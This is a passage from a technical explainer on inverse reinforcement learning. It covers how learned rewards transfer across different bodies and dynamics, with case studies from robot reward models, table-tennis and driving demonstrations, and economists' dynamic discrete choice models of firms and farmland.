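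The number of trajectories that Rob-ReL needs grows polynomially with the size of the problem, though with the fifth power of its length. The proof requires at least one reward that satisfies every piece of feedback by a margin. This excludes feedback that a demonstrator is perfectly optimal, because no reward can make a demonstrator better than optimal.

### Averaging over the remaining rewards

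Guarding against the worst reward may be too cautious if that reward is unlikely. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose the policy with the smallest average loss over the feasible rewards. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so this policy is also the best one for the average reward, which they call the centroid.

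It is difficult to decide which rewards to average over and how to weight them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally makes some expert policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data. They therefore limit the value function and the gaps between actions, both calculated under the expert's dynamics. Within these limits, equal weights favour no policy.

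The formulas for the centroid are very simple. For an entropy-regularised expert, the limits on v are symmetric around zero in each state, so the shaping terms average to zero and the centroid is the myopic reward, λ log π(a|s). For a deterministic expert, the centroid after rescaling is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others. In states the expert never visits, the algorithm gives each of the k actions the same reward, 1/k.

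Like the myopic reward, the centroid therefore misdirects B by making it copy A's choices. Lazzati and Metelli saw the same tendency on a 10-by-10 grid where they reversed the effects of the arrow actions after the demonstrations. The resulting policy tended to "replay" the expert's actions, much like a policy designed to match the expert's state-action visits as closely as possible. Copying the actions is reasonable only if the expert cared about the actions themselves rather than where they led. The test had no true reward to judge the result against.

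Whether the average reward sends B to the right state depends on how the rewards are weighted. In the two-state example, weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally gives an average v(0) − v(1) of about 0.53, just above the threshold of 0.5. This sends B to the wrong state, but slightly different limits on the rewards would send it to the right one. Lazzati and Metelli use weights that favor no particular expert behavior in the expert's own environment, but they show that this neutrality can fail under other dynamics, which is where the learner wants to use the reward.

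A big advantage of the centroid is that the learner can estimate it by counting actions, without knowing the dynamics. For a deterministic expert, the estimate is exact once the demonstrations include every state that the expert can visit. For a stochastic expert, the number of demonstrations needed grows with 1/ε² and is larger when the least likely actions and states are rarer. Planning with the centroid in the expert's own environment gives a policy that is also optimal under the true reward.

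In other cases, the learner knows only that it has minimised the average loss under weights it chose itself, and the loss under the true reward may still be large. The worst-case approach gives an upper bound on that loss, as long as the true reward is in the feasible set. However, the learner has to know the relevant dynamics and accept a poorer result in ordinary cases. Lazzati and Metelli also note that finding a worst-case policy is generally computationally hard because it involves maximising a convex function. Where the computation is feasible, the learner can act on the demonstrations it has if the bound is small. If the bound is large, they recommend collecting more feedback where possible.

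## What has been found with robots, people and firms?

The studies of robots, table tennis players, drivers and landowners described here provide evidence on practical questions, such as whether a reward learned from agents with different bodies is useful to an agent with a new one. None of them directly tests the rank condition. That would require real agents who share a known reward but have different dynamics, so that researchers could compare the recovered reward with the true one.

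### Learning from videos of different bodies

A person asked to put five pens in a cup will probably scoop up all five, but a robot with a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one at a time. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) use this example in *XIRL* to explain why it is hard for a robot to copy a person's movements. Their method learns from videos what progress on the task looks like, then rewards the robot for making progress.

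The videos don't record actions, and all of them end in success. A neural network called an encoder turns each frame into 32 numbers. Training repeats three steps:

1. Pick a frame in one video and find its closest match in another, which may show a different body. The match is a weighted average of frames, with more weight on the closer ones.
2. Find the frame in the first video that is closest to this match.
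3. Adjust the encoder so that the round trip ends nearer to the frame where it began.

The round trips work best when frames from the same stage of the task get similar numbers, even if the bodies look different. After training, the method averages the numbers for the last frames of all the videos to get a goal g. If φ(s) stands for the encoder's numbers in state s, the reward is

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ,

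where κ sets the scale. The reward rises as the scene comes to look more like a finished task, and the robot uses reinforcement learning to find out how its own body can bring that about.

Zakka and colleagues tested a shared reward on a simulated sweeping task with four bodies: three sticks of different lengths and a gripper. Each body had to push three objects into a marked zone and supplied 1,000 demonstrations. The researchers learned a reward from three of the bodies and used it to train the fourth. Over five training runs per body, the new body did significantly better than with other learned rewards. In some cases it learned faster than with the true reward, which was given only at the end of each attempt. The researchers also learned a reward from videos of real people and used it to train a simulated robot arm, but didn't train a real robot.

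The sweeping test doesn't separate the effect of different dynamics from the effect of different demonstrations. On average, the gripper's demonstrations took more than twice as long as the long stick's, and they covered much more of the area. A good result on the fourth body could therefore mean that the reward works with new dynamics, in new places, or both. Telling these apart would require comparing different bodies in the same places, and then the same body in different places.

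### What visible progress leaves out

A reward computed from camera images avoids the mistake that misdirected agent B in the two-state example, where the learned reward was attached to the action "move" instead of arrival in state 1. The encoder never receives the actions, so the reward can't depend on them directly. If the reward is higher in state 1, B will take whichever action leads there.

The drawback is the assumption that the reward depends only on the visible state, which is false for the delivery robots. Suppose a progress reward gives 1 for each step at the dock and 0 everywhere else. For the strong robot, the corridor is then worth 9 and the ramp 8.55, so it takes the corridor. Under the true reward, the ramp is better by 1.55, because the corridor carries a penalty of 3 and the ramp only 1. The progress reward omits these penalties, and if they represent battery charge, no camera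 will show them. The weak robot still makes the right choice, so a test on that robot alone would miss the error.

The reward needs to account for some risks but not others. It can leave out the weak robot's chance of stalling, because a stalled robot visibly fails to arrive and the robot's own dynamics determine how often that happens. But strain on a joint may be invisible until the joint breaks, and videos that all end in success don't show how bad a failure is. When Zakka and colleagues applied their reward to a simulated arm that hit a drawer instead of opening it, the arm received partial reward for moving in the right direction. They count this as an advantage because it helps a beginner find the drawer, but it would also reward a fragile arm for crashing.

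### Reward models trained on many robots

More recent work trains one reward model on many robots and tasks. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model that could already process images and text, and trains it on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Given an instruction and a video, the model estimates progress at each frame on a scale from 0 to 1. It is also trained to pick which of two videos shows the task done better, so it can learn from failed attempts that have no progress labels.

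In successful demonstrations, the label for frame t of a video with T frames is t/T, so the labels still depend on each robot's dynamics. Suppose a fast robot reaches the cup after 10 of its 40 steps, and a slow one after 60 of its 100. The same scene, with a gripper at the cup, then gets a label of 0.25 from one robot and 0.6 from the other. This disagreement can change which policy is optimal if the estimate is itself the reward. It would not if the estimate were only the potential in Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping bonus, added to a correct reward for success, because any function of the state can be the potential without changing which policies are optimal.

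Liang and colleagues also train on videos with a segment played backwards, labelled with falling progress, and on videos paired with the wrong instruction, labelled with zero progress. These examples teach the model that time can pass without progress, but the labels for successful videos still depend on each robot's speed.

The same concern applies to testing. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns that a benchmark made up only of steady successes can't distinguish real progress from elapsed time, and recommends testing on failures, reversals and recoveries. In *GenFlowRL* (2025), for example, the reward comes from how objects move in videos of human hands, with five demonstrations for each of four tasks, including pouring and folding. On a real robot arm, this reward rose steadily during each task. But the arm was replaying movements matched to the human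 ones, so a reward that measured only elapsed time would also have risen steadily.

Liang and colleagues have stronger evidence, from tests of their model on recordings from six new scenes at three institutions. On average, its ranking of progress correlated 14% better with the correct order than the best earlier models' rankings did, and it was 32% better in relative terms at telling successful attempts from poor ones. When they used it to train real robots in several ways, success rates were 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative. According to *HELP* (2026), the held-out recordings differ from the training data in institution, robot body, camera position and scene, so the headline gains don't show how well the model handles a new body when everything else stays the same.

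*RoboValue* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. It keeps the goals of the tasks fixed and changes the robot's body in one set of tests and the environment in another. On new bodies, the models largely kept the strengths they had on familiar ones, except that all three of the models that were best at judging outcomes got worse at following progress that depends on remembering what happened earlier in the task. Recognising a finished task thus transferred better than tracking the steps towards it. A model calibrated with a single demonstration could likewise still recognise success on new bodies, but it lost some of its ability to follow progress.

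Even here, a new body changes the appearance and style of movement as well as the transition dynamics. The scores measure the quality of the model's estimates, not the behaviour of a robot trained on them, so they don't show whether the remaining errors would make a robot behave wrongly.

The rank condition doesn't apply to any of these reward models, because none of them infers the reward by finding one that makes the demonstrator's choices optimal. They learn what counts as progress from labels, which removes the shaping ambiguity, but the reward can be no better than the labels.

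### Shared goals and personal styles

People who share a goal often pursue it differently. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, model this by giving demonstrator i the reward

r_i(s,a) = r(s,a) + α_i u_i(s,a),

where r is the shared task reward, u_i is a reward for that person's style and α_i is a weight chosen in advance. The learner fits all the r_i to the demonstrations by adversarial IRL. Since one could add any function to r and subtract it from every style, the demonstrations alone can't determine the split. A penalty on large style rewards settles the matter by keeping as much as possible in the shared part.

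In simulation, where the true reward is known, separating the shared reward from the style rewards worked well. With 20 styles of balancing a pendulum on a cart, the shared reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for ordinary adversarial IRL, which had mixed some of the styles into its reward. With two styles of moving a one-legged "hopper", hopping and crawling, the correlation was 0.943, compared with 0.89 for the ordinary method. The style rewards were harder to recover. In the pendulum task, their average correlation with the true styles was 0.779, compared with 0.635 when adversarial IRL learned from each style separately.

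Chen and colleagues then asked ten students to guide a robot arm through table tennis strokes. Each student demonstrated a push, a slice and a topspin on both the forehand and the backhand, three times each. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. Its best stroke was topspin, with which it returned 90% successfully. The true reward was unknown this time, so the researchers checked whether the shared reward was higher for successful returns. It averaged 1.476 on demonstrations that returned the ball and 1.284 on copies edited to make the return fail.

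This is a useful result with a real robot, but the styles were strokes assigned to the students, and the learner knew which stroke each recording showed. All the students moved the same robot arm, so the experiment had no differences in dynamics.

### Could a style be a difference in ability?

Outside such an experiment, people often adopt a style because of what they can do. Chen and colleagues give the example of tennis players, who choose a strategy according to their own skills and their opponent's. But their model assumes that every demonstrator has the same dynamics, so if one player serves less well than the others, the model can account for the resulting behaviour only through the style reward.

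Suppose nine delivery robots have strong motors and one has a weak motor. A learner knows every part of the reward except the ramp's, and assumes that all ten motors are strong. As before, it infers a ramp reward of −5.05 from the weak robot instead of −1. If it minimizes the total size of the styles, the shared ramp reward is −1 and the weak robot has a "style" of −4.05, which reflects only its motor.

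The two explanations predict different behavior if someone replaces the motor. A robot that avoided the ramp because its motor was weak will now take it 82% of the time, while one that avoided it out of dislike will still take it 8% of the time. Watching the same person before and after an injury, or with better equipment, can therefore help separate style from ability, which more recordings under the same conditions can't do.

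A study of highway driving shows how hard the distinction is to make with real people. Ten people drove a simulated car on a three-lane road, and each supplied 50 recordings of 40 seconds. The car controlled its own speed and following distance, so the drivers only decided when to change lanes. The researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of penalties for leaving a free lane on the right unused, changing lanes, and being close to the car in front.

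The method uses the fact that a small change to an optimal policy has almost no effect on its return. It fits a policy to a driver's choices, estimates how small changes to that policy would alter each penalty, and looks for weights on the penalties that make these effects cancel out. It needs no model of the dynamics, but the drivers must be close to optimal.

The method then sorted the drivers into four groups by how similar their reward weights were. Three drivers kept to the right and overtook slow vehicles. Five rarely used the right lane and mainly avoided getting stuck behind another car. The last two were each in a group alone. Even within a group, a policy copied from one driver could predict another's choices poorly, which supports the idea that people can share a reward without sharing a policy. However, nobody knew the drivers' true rewards, so the researchers could only compare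 the weights with how each person seemed to drive.

All ten drivers used the same car, which rules out differences between vehicles but not between drivers. One of the two drivers who were each grouped alone changed lanes rarely and took a long time to decide. The weights represent this as a preference, but slow reactions or unfamiliarity with the controls could produce a similar record. Traffic also varied between recordings, and two drivers never moved to the left. The study therefore can't separate preferences from abilities, or either of them from the situations each driver met.

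*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* finds that several imperfect experts can greatly shrink the set of possible rewards if the learner knows how far each falls short of optimal performance. But the learner has to compare each person with the best that person could do, as with the weak delivery robot, or it will count inability as a mistake.

### Which economic predictions survive a wrong assumption about payoffs

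Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice models, where a firm or a person repeatedly picks one of a few options and each choice affects later conditions. The economist fixes the reward for one option, the anchor action, in advance. Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out when an error in that reward makes a prediction wrong.

Let P⁰ be the table of transition probabilities for the anchor action and Pᵃ the table for another action a. If the anchor's rewards are wrong by δ, a list with one number per state, then the rewards for action a must be wrong by M_a δ to fit the same choices, where

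M_a = (I − γPᵃ)(I − γP⁰)⁻¹.

When only the transition probabilities change, the predicted behaviour is correct for every possible δ exactly when the change leaves M_a the same for every action. This condition is equivalent to Rolland and colleagues' condition for transfer from a single agent.

In the two-state example, r′ came from fixing the reward for "stay" at zero, which is 1 too low in state 1. To fit A's behaviour despite this error, the reward for "move" must rise by 9 in state 0 and fall by 10 in state 1. Under B's dynamics, it would instead have to fall by 0.47 in state 0 and 0.53 in state 1 to leave behaviour unchanged.

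Economists also transfer payoffs between groups, for example to predict how one generation of workers would behave with another's preferences. Kalouptsidi and colleagues analyse this for two groups and two actions. If the economist transfers the payoffs of both actions, the prediction is independent of the anchor if and only if M_a is the same for both groups, as it is when they have the same dynamics. If the economist transfers the payoffs of only one action, the prediction always depends on the anchor.

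Correct assumptions about the form of the payoffs make more predictions safe. Suppose an economist can measure how a firm's profits depend on demand, and the only unknowns are costs that don't depend on demand, such as the cost of entering the market. A wrong anchor then distorts only the estimates of those costs. Because the firm can't influence demand, predictions about a change in how demand evolves don't depend on the anchor. Predictions about a change in the effects of the firm's own actions are still safe only if M_a, calculated for the part of the state that the firm controls, stays the same.

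Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. As in the investment and sepsis simulations, the true payoffs are known, so estimates can be checked against them. Entering costs 9, staying in has a fixed cost of 5.5, and leaving earns a scrap value of 10. An economist who sets the scrap value to zero infers an entry cost of −0.5, which would mean the firm is paid to enter. One who sets the fixed cost to zero infers an entry cost of 113.5 and a scrap value of 120. Both versions fit the firm's choices perfectly. The table shows the probability, in per cent, that the firm enters when demand is low.

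| Change | True payoffs | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Demand evolves differently | 87.0 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Subsidy of 0.9 for entering | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Entry cost cut by 10% | 80.3 | 72.5 | 99.8 |
| Entry cost taken from a second market | 91.4 | 81.7 | 100.0 |

With the true payoffs, the third and fourth changes are the same, because 10% of 9 is 0.9. But if the entry cost is wrong, 10% of it is wrong too, and if the cost has the wrong sign, the subsidy becomes a tax. Kalouptsidi and colleagues later studied how far the data can still narrow down predictions that depend on the anchor.

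### A check with farmland prices

The farmland application mentioned earlier uses real records from 515 American counties for 2010 to 2013 and from 132 counties for 2008 to 2013. Each year, the owner of a field either plants crops or doesn't. The state includes market conditions and the number of years since the field was last in crops.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated the model in two ways. The first follows common practice by setting the switching costs of not planting to zero. The second replaces this assumption with the prices at which fields were sold, used as a measure of the value function V. This remedy is unusually direct because an agent's choices do not determine V(s). The table gives the average cost of planting, in dollars per acre.

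| Years since the last crop | Not planting set to zero | Using land prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 722 | 1,229 |
| 1 | 2,584 | 1,119 |
| 2 or more | 5,071 | 4,530 |

The estimates are imprecise, but a statistical test rejected the assumption that the costs of not planting are zero. The versions also give opposite results for the effect of leaving a field unplanted for a year, which lets the soil recover. In the first version, a year's rest appears to make planting far more expensive, while in the second it makes planting slightly cheaper.

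For a lasting change in crop returns, both versions give a long-run elasticity of 0.57, so a 10% rise in returns increases cropland by nearly 6%. They disagree about the fertiliser tax, which the researchers represent as an increase in the cost of replanting equal to a tenth of what a year's rest saves. In the first version that saving is negative, so the tax works like a subsidy and cropland grows by 32%. With land prices, cropland shrinks by 16%. (The paper's printed formula has the opposite sign, but its results and explanation match this description.)

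The study used land prices to correct the error, which depends on land selling for what it is worth to a farmer. Near a growing town, a buyer may be paying for the chance to build houses. The study doesn't test whether a second agent would also have corrected the error, because the number of years since the last crop follows the same rule on every field.
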